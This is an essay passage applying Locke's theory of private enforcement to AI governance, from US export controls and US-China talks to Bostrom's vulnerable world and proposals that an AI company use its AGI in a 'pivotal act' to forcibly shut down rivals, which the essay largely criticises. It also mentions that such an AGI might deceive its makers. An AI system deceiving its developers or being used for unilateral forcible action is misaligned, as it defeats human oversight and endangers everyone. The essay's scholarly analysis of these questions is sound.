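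Suppose Abe is innocent, and ten islanders each consider separately whether to flog him. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that he is guilty. The chance that a given islander gets it right is 0.95, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. Abe therefore has a 40 per cent chance of a flogging he does not deserve. In general, if *n* independent parties may each act and each errs with probability *p*, the chance of at least one wrongful act is

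1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With fifty islanders the risk rises to 92 per cent. For the risk with ten islanders to fall back to 5 per cent, each could err only about once in two hundred cases. If the ten voted instead, and flogged Abe only when at least six thought him guilty, the chance of a mistake would be about three in a million.

This makes precise a weakness in Locke's scheme that his rules of conduct do not address. He tells each punisher to be calm and proportionate, but the danger comes from giving all ten islanders permission to punish, even though an islander who is wrong one time in twenty may be doing as well as anyone could ask.

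The 40 per cent figure depends on the islanders' errors being independent, and they seldom would be. If all ten rely on the same lying witness, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and if their errors coincide completely, the risk stays at 5 per cent however many islanders there are. But shared errors also make the vote less useful, since six people who believe the same liar are as likely to be wrong as one. The islanders may also talk before anyone acts, and those who are mistaken may find out. And someone who thinks Abe is guilty may still do nothing, because punishing him takes effort and could bring retaliation. The same reluctance ruined cooperation in Nikiforakis's experiment, but here it would protect Abe.

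The formula also leaves out the mistake of failing to act when someone should. Suppose Abe is guilty and about to kill someone, and each islander has an even chance of missing the danger or being too timid to act. One islander alone would fail half the time, but all ten would fail only about once in a thousand. Many independent enforcers are therefore an advantage when inaction would be disastrous and a wrongful intervention would do little irreparable harm, but a serious drawback when the intervention is severe or irreversible, as killing a suspect is.

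Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should be readier to conform to the group's judgement, for instance by discussing the matter first or deferring to a majority, though they do not conclude that nobody should ever act alone. A would-be enforcer who cannot consult anyone can at least ask why the others, with the same evidence, have held back. If nine sensible people have looked at the case and left Abe alone, that is some reason to think he is innocent. It is a weaker reason if they would have had to bear the burden of punishing him themselves, because they may think he is guilty and be waiting for someone else to act.

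## Whether the world is in a state of nature over AI

Locke's state of nature is a relation between parties, so anyone who says the world is in a state of nature over AI has to specify which parties lack a common judge. A developer in California answers to the same courts as its neighbours. It shares some courts with a developer in Beijing, but the American and Chinese governments share almost none.

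### A developer and its own government

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the maker of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

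So Anthropic has a superior that can take its products off the market. But Locke also says rulers should govern by standing laws that people know, not by "extemporary decrees" (section 131). Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, measure AI governance against five theories of political authority and read Locke as requiring laws that are general, known and prospective. A licensing system that the government says does not exist can hardly meet that standard. A company that objects can sue, but on fewer grounds than usual, because Congress has exempted export controls from the statute under which courts usually review agencies' decisions.

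This is poor government by Locke's standards, but it is still government, because courts hear constitutional claims, Congress can change the law, and voters can replace members of Congress.

The European Union's law is more settled. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. A legislature that postpones a duty is using its authority, whether or not the delay is wise.

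The Act's more important gap here is that it does not cover systems built only for military or national security purposes, or most research done before a product reaches the market. It may therefore not apply to a dangerous system that nobody has tried to sell. The developer of such a system is still subject to a government, which could pass another law forbidding the work.

### Neighbours under the same law

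Suppose a man in San Francisco believes that a developer across town is about to endanger everyone. He and the developer live under the same laws, so on Locke's account he has no right to punish the developer himself. He keeps only the right to defend himself against force that leaves him no time to appeal to the law.

The courts may not help him much. American federal courts hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury or are about to, and a general fear of a new model is unlikely to count, even if he is right about the danger. Chung and Schiff point out that AI tends to cause collective, diffuse harms that fit badly into laws made for individual claims and faulty products.

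Locke would send him to the legislature, though this will not satisfy someone who thinks it will take years to act when the developer needs only months. If a slow legislature were enough to restore the right to punish, nearly everyone with a grievance would have it, and people would gain little by forming a government. Simmons's view that most citizens never gave up the right does not help the man much, because he would still have to show that the developer has broken the law of nature, and building something he thinks is dangerous is not obviously a breach.

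### Developers in different countries

Locke's Swiss and Indian seem a closer match for two developers in different countries. Suppose one in California and one in Beijing promise to warn each other of dangerous faults in their models. For Locke, the promise binds them even if they have no common judge. If the Beijing company hides a fault, the Californian one might claim the right to enforce the bargain, as the Swiss could in the woods.

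The companies have more access to judges than the Swiss and the Indian had. They can agree to arbitration, and more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have promised in the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce foreign arbitrators' awards. Each can also sue in the courts of the other's country. If both sell models in the European Union, both must obey the AI Act there, wherever they are based. They therefore have a common judge for most commercial disputes, but not for the complaint that one company's research endangers the other's country.

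Even for that complaint, Locke does not let the Californian company act by itself. In sections 145 to 147 he describes the federative power, which covers war, peace, alliances and all other dealings with outsiders. Members of a commonwealth are still separate persons in relation to one another, but they make "one body" in relation to the rest of mankind. The public therefore manages any quarrel between a member and an outsider, and an injury to one member engages the whole society in getting reparation.

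This fits awkwardly with the story of the Swiss and the Indian. If the Swiss belongs to a commonwealth, their quarrel is his government's business, yet Locke says the two men are in a state of nature. He does not explain how both can be true. Perhaps the Swiss keeps the right but may use it only where his government cannot act for him, as in a forest thousands of miles from home. A company with offices in San Francisco and lobbyists in Washington is not in that position. Locke also says in section 148 that putting the force of the public under different commands would sooner or later cause "disorder and ruin". He was thinking of divided governments, but his reason also applies to companies that conduct their own foreign policy.

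The same rule covers someone in Nairobi harmed by a foreign model. Her government may take up her claim, as modern international law also allows. Whether the claim succeeds depends on how much a rich country wants to avoid offending Kenya. Locke's scheme gives weak states the same rights as strong ones, but they must press those rights with whatever power they have.

### States and their treaties

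Locke says that independent rulers stay in the state of nature "whether they are, or are not, in league with others", unless they agree to become one body politic. On this test, the United States and China would remain in a state of nature even if they signed an AI treaty, however strict.

The test may be too strict. France and Germany share a legislature for most commercial uses of AI, a court in Luxembourg, and a Commission that can take either of them to that court. But they keep their own armies, and either may leave the Union, so it is doubtful whether they have become one body politic. In section 19 Locke asks only whether people have a common superior on earth "with authority to judge between them", and France and Germany plainly have one for these purposes. That wording suits his argument better, because he thinks people in the state of nature lack someone to appeal to. Under it,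 two states can also leave the state of nature over one subject and stay in it over another. France and Germany would still be in it over military AI, which the AI Act does not cover.

The United States and China are much closer to a state of nature. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985 and the People's Republic has never given one, so the court could hear an AI dispute between them only by special agreement or under a particular treaty. The United Nations Security Council has wider authority. It could declare an AI project a threat to peace and order a state to stop it, and every UN member has promised to carry out the Council's decisions. But the United States and China can each veto any such order. Brazil and Nigeria, which have no veto, therefore have a common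 judge of a kind, though a political one, while the United States and China have one only when neither uses its veto.

The Council also lacks the force its founders meant it to have. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, describes wartime plans for an international air force that could respond at once to aggression. Governments settled for lending the Council their own troops, under agreements they would negotiate "as soon as possible". More than eighty years later, no state has concluded one.

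### What the newer bodies can enforce

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of forty experts on AI and a regular Global Dialogue between governments. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and they leave out military uses. The panel can warn governments that a system is dangerous but cannot order anyone to switch it off. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

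The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. China took no part in drafting it. States that ratify the treaty are legally bound to apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but they may choose how to deal with other companies. The treaty excludes national defence, lets parties set it aside to protect national security, and mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. These are the activities that would most worry a rival state. Parties must settle disagreements about the treaty's meaning by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, so they have not agreed to any particular judge.

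*Silicon Sovereigns* cites a UN advisory body that examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. Seven rich countries were party to all of them, and more than a hundred countries were party to none. On Locke's principles, a judge whom Canada and Japan have accepted has no authority over countries that have not accepted that judge.

The most relevant arrangement is between the United States and China, the two strongest AI powers. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments issued separate statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese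 one uses "AI". Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

An alert channel can prevent misunderstandings, which is valuable between nuclear powers, but it gives neither side a right to inspect the other's laboratories or a judge to hear its complaints. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements leave unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

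In November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of the promise. One requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and the other requires it only in launching a "major military operation". A system that chose targets for small raids by itself would break the first version but might comply with the second. If the two governments disagree about which version they agreed to, each will interpret the promise for itself.

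### Law without a world sovereign

The American legal scholar Daryl Levinson would object to the suggestion that such promises are not really law because nobody can enforce them. In *Law for Leviathan* (2024), he argues that Hobbes was wrong to think that a sovereign state could not be subject to law. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of the book, sets out his argument. International law has two problems that ordinary law mostly avoids. Nobody can settle its meaning for everyone, and those who make it have no force of their own to uphold it. But constitutional law has the same problems. No power above the American government makes it obey the Constitution, and the judges who rule against a president do not command the army. Someone who says that international law cannot bind states because no sovereign rules them should also say that the Constitution cannot bind the American government.

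This is a good argument against Hobbes but a weaker one against Locke, who already thought that states have duties to one another and must keep their word. He can accept that treaties are law and still say that the parties have no common judge. The comparison with constitutions also fails here, because an American citizen who thinks the government has broken the Constitution can usually find a court to hear the case, while China has no court in which to accuse the United States of breaking the Shenzhen agreement.

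The review criticizes Levinson for still judging law, as Hobbes did, by whether it controls people's behaviour, and so conflating authority with coercion. Locke at least lists the two separately when he says the state of nature lacks both a judge and the power to carry out sentences. The review also cites the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argue that states mostly comply with treaties because the treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. Trump and Xi probably didn't want a machine to start a war by itself, so if both keep their promise, that will be weak evidence that they would keep a harder one.

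Levinson's argument matters more for what states may do to one another. States that join the UN promise not to use force against another state except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. So even when a state and its rival have no common judge, the state may have no right to punish the rival by force, because it has promised not to.

The law of state responsibility similarly limits enforcement short of force. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, an injured state may suspend some of its own obligations to the wrongdoer to make it stop and repair the damage, but not to punish it. The articles leave open how much other states may do. Under these rules, Bea would have a way to get her chickens on Locke's island, but Cal would have no clear right to flog anyone.

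A Lockean could reply that states made the promise expecting the Council to protect them, and that it has failed. The Council has often failed, but the Charter's drafters foresaw that it might not act in time. They kept the right of self-defence for that reason and made no similar exception for punishment.

### Bostrom's semi-anarchic world

Some writers on dangerous technology call the world anarchic for reasons that have little to do with judges. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial and some mixed, but a future one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, and even a few people who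 wanted to use such a bomb could have destroyed many cities.

The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. The condition has three features:

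1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have many different motives. Much of what they do is self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

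Bostrom's test is whether anyone can prevent a disaster, while Locke's is whether anyone has the authority to judge. A man who builds a bomb in his kitchen in Ohio shares a common judge with his neighbours, so Locke would say they are all in civil society. Bostrom would still call their condition semi-anarchic, because the police do not know about the bomb. Every country in history, including the best governed, has been semi-anarchic by his first feature.

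The tests would also differ if one state conquered the rest and watched everyone so closely that nobody could build anything forbidden. Bostrom's first two features would be gone, but Locke would say that the conqueror, who answers to no judge, was still in the state of nature with everyone it ruled. So evidence that the world cannot prevent an AI disaster does not show that any two parties lack a judge, and a power that could prevent such a disaster might have no right to rule. Bostrom's third feature should also worry anyone who wants to rely on private enforcers, since they would come from the same mixed population as the people they hoped to stop.

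Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) takes it seriously but also describes a Friendly World Hypothesis. Under the Friendly World Hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely to find capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two. He also observes that whether something is ruinous depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of nature. For example, a germ that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little in an immune one.

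A critic of Bostrom can build on this by arguing that if vaccines or better-protected computers can remove a danger, the world may become safe without anyone policing every home. Bostrom accepts that such inventions can close a vulnerability, but thinks there may be none for some threats, perhaps including nuclear weapons. A better reply is that a government able to make every serious crime virtually impossible could also commit any crime it liked. Locke feared a ruler who commanded 100,000 men, and this government would have far more power. Bostrom says his argument has to be weighed against other considerations, and the danger of such a government is a very large one.

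### No judge, no power or no will

People who say there is no effective authority over AI may mean that there is no judge, that there is a judge without power, or that there is a judge who will not act. For Locke, these three situations have different consequences.

Where there is no judge, nobody has given up the right to punish, so it doesn't need to be revived. The United States and China are close to this position over AI, except for their promises to each other and the UN.

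A court that cannot enforce its rulings is a harder case. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, and ordered it to pay compensation. The United States did not pay, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, so Nicaragua had no way to collect. Locke says of governments in section 219 that "where the laws cannot be executed, it is all one as if there were ...", but he is describing a ruler who has abandoned his office altogether, leaving the people a confused multitude. A court that fails against one strong defendant has not collapsed in that way. Its ruling still helps to settle who was in the wrong, which neither side could do alone. A state that enforced such a ruling would be relying less on its own judgement than Locke's enforcer does, though it would still have to keep its other promises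 about the use of force.

The most common case over AI is the judge who will not act. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, governments outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new laws on AI for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. In section 11, Locke lets magistrates remit the punishment even of real crimes where the public good does not require it. If a government has heard the warnings about a model and allows its release, it has made a decision, and citizens who disagree have lost an argument. Locke restores their right to use force only when judges openly twist the law to protect wrongdoers. A legislator who honestly thinks the risk is worth taking has not done that, though one who takes a developer's money to ignore the risk might have.

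Foreigners are in a different position, because the American government's decision never bound them. If that government lets a developer take risks that fall partly on Kenyans, Kenya had no voice in the decision and keeps whatever claims it had before. Its complaint is stronger if the purpose was to get ahead of countries like Kenya. So when a government refuses to act, other states keep the rights they had, and its own citizens gain no new ones. Even then, Kant would let those other states use pressure to set up a common judge, but not punish anyone in the meantime.

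### States that rely on themselves

States without a judge mostly protect themselves, and they already do so over AI. AsiaOne reports that the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips a few days before the Shenzhen summit ended. The restrictions include chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that keeping America's lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Refusing to sell chips is not a use of force, and anyone in Locke's state of nature may decline to trade.

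In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect states to go further. They argue that a state which built AI far more capable than people could dominate the others if it kept control of the system, and could endanger everyone if it did not. Its rivals would have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. Since each state knows this, none can expect to win by racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

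This mainly describes what states will do, and they might have no right to do it. In Locke's terms, disabling a project before it has harmed anyone is not punishment. It would count as defence if the project were part of a settled design to attack other countries or to get them into the builder's absolute power. But a government might build much the same system because it wanted better medicines or feared that a rival would build one first. The passengers bound for Algiers had clearer evidence of intent, because their captain kept returning to a course that only slavers would want.

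The danger of losing control fits even less well, because the harm would come by accident rather than by design. A state that carelessly builds something it cannot control is more like the stranger who brings plague to the island. The danger may give others good reason to stop it. But if the United States may disable a Chinese project because nobody can be sure of controlling it, China may disable an American one for the same reason, and both countries have such projects.

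This kind of deterrence requires each side to know what the other will not tolerate. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but progress in a laboratory is gradual and much of it is secret, so one government may think it is well within the limit when its rival thinks otherwise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make their intentions clear in advance. The United States and China could do so through the channel they agreed to in September, but each would still decide for itself whether the other had gone too far.

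## Whether an AI company could hold and use the right

Like governments, private companies could be enforcers. They build most of the leading AI systems, so their staff may see a danger first, and some AI researchers have argued that a company might have to deal with it if nobody else will.

### Whoever is at ground zero

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (October 2022) that he thinks some people will probably have to carry out a "pivotal act", a single large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. They would most likely be the first people to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason about the world as well as humans can. They would use it to stop anyone else from building an unsafe version.

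Soares would prefer a competent worldwide effort. Without one, he writes, preventing a catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero", and he doubts that a committee would do it well. But he thinks a small group must not directly decide how the future goes. The group should end the immediate danger and then pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent.

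Soares does not cite Locke, and neither does his critic Andrew Critch in the two essays he wrote on the subject that year. Still, Locke and Soares both start from the lack of an authority and conclude that someone who is in a position to act may do so. Soares's rule against deciding the future also resembles Locke's rule that a just victor gains no right to govern. But Soares wants to prevent a disaster, not to punish an offence, and he does not explain why the people whose work the company stops would have to accept this.

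He relies instead on the character of those who would act. He writes that people able to solve such a hard technical problem will tend to be willing to give up the power that solving it brings, and that all the serious researchers he knows of are trying not to impose their own values. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and a company's owners can replace its researchers.

### Critch on planning to act alone

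Critch, an AI researcher, had already attacked such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He said he had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AGI companies to shut down their rivals by force, though he did not think OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic held this view. He set out their reasoning in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
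2. If the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to shut the others down.

Critch accepts the first two steps, except that in the second he would say "the world" lets the projects continue. He denies that the third follows. Well before it has AGI, a company will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those people can then help to bring in regulation, so the company would provide evidence and leave the judgment to others.

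He also thinks that the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company that means to shut down its rivals has to hire people who can tolerate being at odds with the rest of the world. Other institutions will distrust them, and as the staff grows, they will come to distrust one another. If the company gets a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them. Employees who leave will spread word of the plan, and frightened rivals will race harder and take more risks. Kant made a similar objection to states that announce a policy of preventive attack.

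Critch thinks that humanity should have some emergency means of forcibly shutting down an AI system that is out of control, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to use it.

Readers disagreed about whether Critch's alternative was realistic. One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that acting alone is "a far easier problem", even allowing for all the harms Critch describes. Another asks what the company would do the next day. Every government would regard it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild what they had lost, so the company would need to be able to defeat every army and might then have to govern.

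In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch proposed instead that many states and companies each carry out part of the change, so that no single institution imposed it. He thinks this would be safer, because it could happen piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would need to fear one group's plans for the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied by asking who would run the resulting system and what would happen to countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than a pivotal act only because it was vaguer.

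Yudkowsky is right that sharing out the work does not remove the force, but it does change who has to agree to it. If each state decides what happens in its own territory, most of the people affected at least have a government that can say no. That matters a great deal to both Locke and Kant, though the countries that refuse are still a problem.

Commenters on Soares's essay also disagreed about time. One of his defenders thought there might be only one to five years between AI that matches the best scientists and AI that far surpasses them, which would be too little time to build new international institutions by slow consensus. Another reader replied that states can agree on arms control faster than that. The 1972 agreements on nuclear and biological weapons came about twelve and four years, respectively, after the ideas behind them, and the New START arms treaty took about two. Locke lets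 people defend themselves when the law cannot act in time, so a Lockean would need to know which commenter is right.

### From companies to treaties

Soares now argues mainly for government action. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports a March talk at Harvard in which he called for an end to developing superintelligence, meaning a machine better than humans at every mental task. Governments could shut down the research or restrict access to the computing power it needs. He thinks this would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because few suppliers can make the chips.

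His colleagues at MIRI have worked out what such a policy might involve. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an internationally coordinated halt. They treat a US government race to control AI worldwide as a separate scenario. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It relies on inspections and sanctions, and allows the parties to disrupt a forbidden project if those fail. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

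In April 2026, after someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that unlawful violence could not prevent a catastrophe, because the research would carry on elsewhere. Stopping 5 per cent of it would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of the victims. In his view, a ban could work if it applied everywhere and people knew what it forbade, since they could then avoid having force used against them by complying. He accepts that states might have to use military force against a country that defied the ban.

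Most of this argument is about what would work. It gives a strong reason not to attack any one project, but leaves open whether someone who really could prevent the catastrophe would have a right to. Commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* noticed this. One asks what people should do if the law refuses to act. Another says that predictable, rule-governed force need not come from the state, citing Parliament's war against Charles I. This reader thinks Parliament's force was legitimate because it followed norms that the king was breaking.

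That comment comes closer to Locke than anything in Soares or Critch, since Locke also held that power returns to the people when their rulers betray them. But an AI company is not much like Parliament, because its directors represent its shareholders, while Parliament claimed to represent the country and had voters, however few.

Locke's question would also arise under a treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces a treaty article under which each party must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in countries outside the treaty. Those countries have not accepted any judge, so the parties would be enforcing a rule against them without their agreement. The parties would have to justify this as self-defence or by something like Locke's right. They would be in a better position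 than a company, because many governments would have had to agree first.

### Whether building it is an offence

Locke allows force against someone who has broken the law of nature or shown a settled design to use force on others. Developers who think their system is safe seem to have done neither. They mean no harm, they are not trying to get anyone into their power, and their system has not harmed anyone yet.

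The best reply is that imposing a grave risk on people without their consent is wrong, even if the harm never comes. Suppose a man bets a friend that a revolver with one bullet in its ten chambers won't fire. To settle the bet, he points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. It doesn't fire, and she never finds out. He had nothing against her, but he still wronged her, and anyone who saw him raise the gun would have had the right to knock it out of his hand.

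Nozick could not find a precise level at which a risk becomes too great, but a line that permits driving to the shops would still forbid this. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts think there is around a 10 per cent chance that future AI will cause human extinction. The revolver has the same chance of firing, but the risk from AI applies to about eight billion people, so the expected deaths are 800 million. Even a risk of one in ten thousand would mean 800,000 expected deaths. If running a particular system carried a risk anything like these, it would be hard to deny that running it was a serious wrong. Locke's duty to preserve the rest of mankind supports this conclusion, at least on the wider reading of the law of nature. On Mack's narrower reading, someone would first have to show that endangering people invades their rights.

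Sincerity is not a complete defence. A man who honestly believes a revolver is empty is blameless if he checked every chamber, but reckless if he only glanced at it. Some AI developers do not claim to believe that their work is safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 per cent. His estimate was for AI in general, not for his own company's next model, but having given it, he cannot claim he was unaware of the danger.

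An AI developer can defend taking part by saying that others would build the technology anyway. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given this reason. It is a bad excuse if it means only that someone else would have done the same harm, but a better one if taking part lowers the total risk. A passenger who seizes the wheel of a runaway bus also endangers everyone aboard, but does them no wrong if that is their best chance of survival. However, every developer can claim to be the safest one to build the technology, and they cannot all be right.

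Developers who have been careful but are mistaken have committed no offence, so nobody may punish them. It might still be permissible to stop them, as the islanders might keep a plague-stricken stranger on his boat. Locke comes near to saying so in section 159 of the *Second Treatise*, where he explains why rulers sometimes need to set the law aside. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire spreading from the house next door. So he did not think that only wrongdoers could lose their property in an emergency. But he gave this discretion to rulers, and in his example everyone can see the fire. A builder who pulled down a competitor's house because he expected a fire next month could not use Locke's example to justify it.

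Consent is a further difficulty, because no developer could ask eight billion people for permission. If each of them had a veto, nobody could do anything that put others at risk. People can only agree to such risks through public rules, which is close to Kant's reason for wanting a legislature. Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, forbids training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetical operations, and requires approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24. A developer who exceeded the limit would commit an offence whether or not the model was dangerous, just as a driver can break the speed limit on an empty road.

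The limit is partly arbitrary. Nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, so the draft sets it low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the limit allows, and it was plainly not a crime against the law of nature. A rule can make such training an offence only for those it binds, and a company could not bind its competitors to the limit by calling it sensible.

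### What the enforcer would have to know

Experts disagree widely about the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had presented work at leading AI conferences or similar venues. In it, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio estimated 20 per cent that year. Soares and Yudkowsky think that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. A Lawfare review of their book calls this claim unproven because it depends on three open questions.

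Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years (interview from June 2026, summarised in Reed 2026). He thinks AI companies' plans for controlling it might work, but that the companies lack compelling evidence that those plans will still work once AI surpasses human ability.

If Irving is right, developers cannot claim to have shown that their system is safe, and a would-be enforcer cannot claim to know that it is deadly. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the developers, because they are exposing everyone else to the risk. If they fail to meet it, they ought to stop, but it does not follow that any company that thinks they should stop may make them stop.

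An enforcer needs to know much more than that AI is dangerous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* divides the claim that building superintelligence causes catastrophe into four parts, all of which must be true. To justify an immediate treaty, it must also be true that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe and that it must come now. The paper finds that Soares and Yudkowsky argue for these last two claims far less fully in their book.

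A company proposing to use force would have to argue for force instead of the treaty. Suppose it was 90 per cent sure of each of the six claims, and that the claims were independent. The chance that all six were true would be about 53 per cent, so the company would have a nearly even chance of being wrong about at least one. The chance that the four claims about catastrophe were all true would be about 66 per cent. That would be an overwhelming reason for governments to agree on a halt, which they could relax later if the fear proved groundless. It would be a weaker reason for one company to do something it could not undo, because the company would also have to be right that force is the best remedy and that it cannot wait.

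The company would also be risking other people's lives. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that if one country seemed about to gain AI far more powerful than anyone else's, other governments might fear for their survival and be tempted to start a preventive conflict. A company that showed it could shut down foreign projects would give them good reason for that fear. If it used its own AGI to do so, everyone's safety would depend on that AGI being under control, and Critch points out that it might be deceiving its makers. The company would then be imposing a grave risk on everyone without their consent, which is what it accused its rival of doing. It could answer that it was lowering the total risk, but its rival could make the same claim.

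### Who the right would belong to

Locke gives the right to punish to "every man" and bases it on the equality of creatures "of the same species and rank". A company is not such a creature. The law creates it, gives it its powers and can dissolve it, so it never held a natural right of its own before government existed. Grotius argued that the Dutch East India Company could enforce the law of nature at sea, but he was its lawyer, and he thought that private people in general had the right.

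The obvious reply is that a company consists of people, who have natural rights and do not lose them by working together. The *Second Treatise of Government* also lets anyone help the victim of an attack. If three shop assistants hold off a robber together, their right to do so does not depend on the shop having a natural right of self-defence. On this view, a company defending itself is just many people defending themselves at once.

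This is a good reply, but it gives the company only the rights its staff already had. Like other members of a commonwealth, the staff have handed over their power to punish and kept a right to resist force when there is no time to appeal to the law. A thousand people with that right can resist more effectively than one, but they still may not punish anybody or use force against a danger that their government has had time to consider.

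Simmons would say that most of the company's members have not given up their right to punish, because they never consented to their government. They may still have that right, but only as individuals, as everyone else does. They cannot pool the rights of people who have not joined them, such as colleagues who disagree. They also aren't entitled to use the company's computers as they like. Shareholders paid for those to develop and sell AI, and the law generally lets people form companies only for lawful purposes. This objection about the computers is not decisive, since anyone may take a stranger's fire extinguisher in a fire, but it is another reason to doubt that the company as such is exercising its members' rights.

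Competition is a more serious difficulty. Locke wanted common judges because self-love makes people partial, and few people have more to gain from a guilty verdict than the accused's main competitor. Even honest directors may be partial, because they have spent years believing that their own company's approach is the safe one. Locke's rule that a just conqueror may recover his losses but may not enrich himself suggests a test: a company that stopped a rival should gain nothing by it. The company would have to stop its own similar work too, or put that work under someone else's control. The plan that Critch criticised fails this test, because the company would need to keep the most powerful system in the world to carry it out.

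The amount of power the company needs is itself a problem. Suppose first that it can stop only one rival. Others will continue, as Yudkowsky says, and the company will have gained a little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Stopping a single firm would probably gain less. A few months would help a lot if governments were about to agree on a halt, but otherwise very little.

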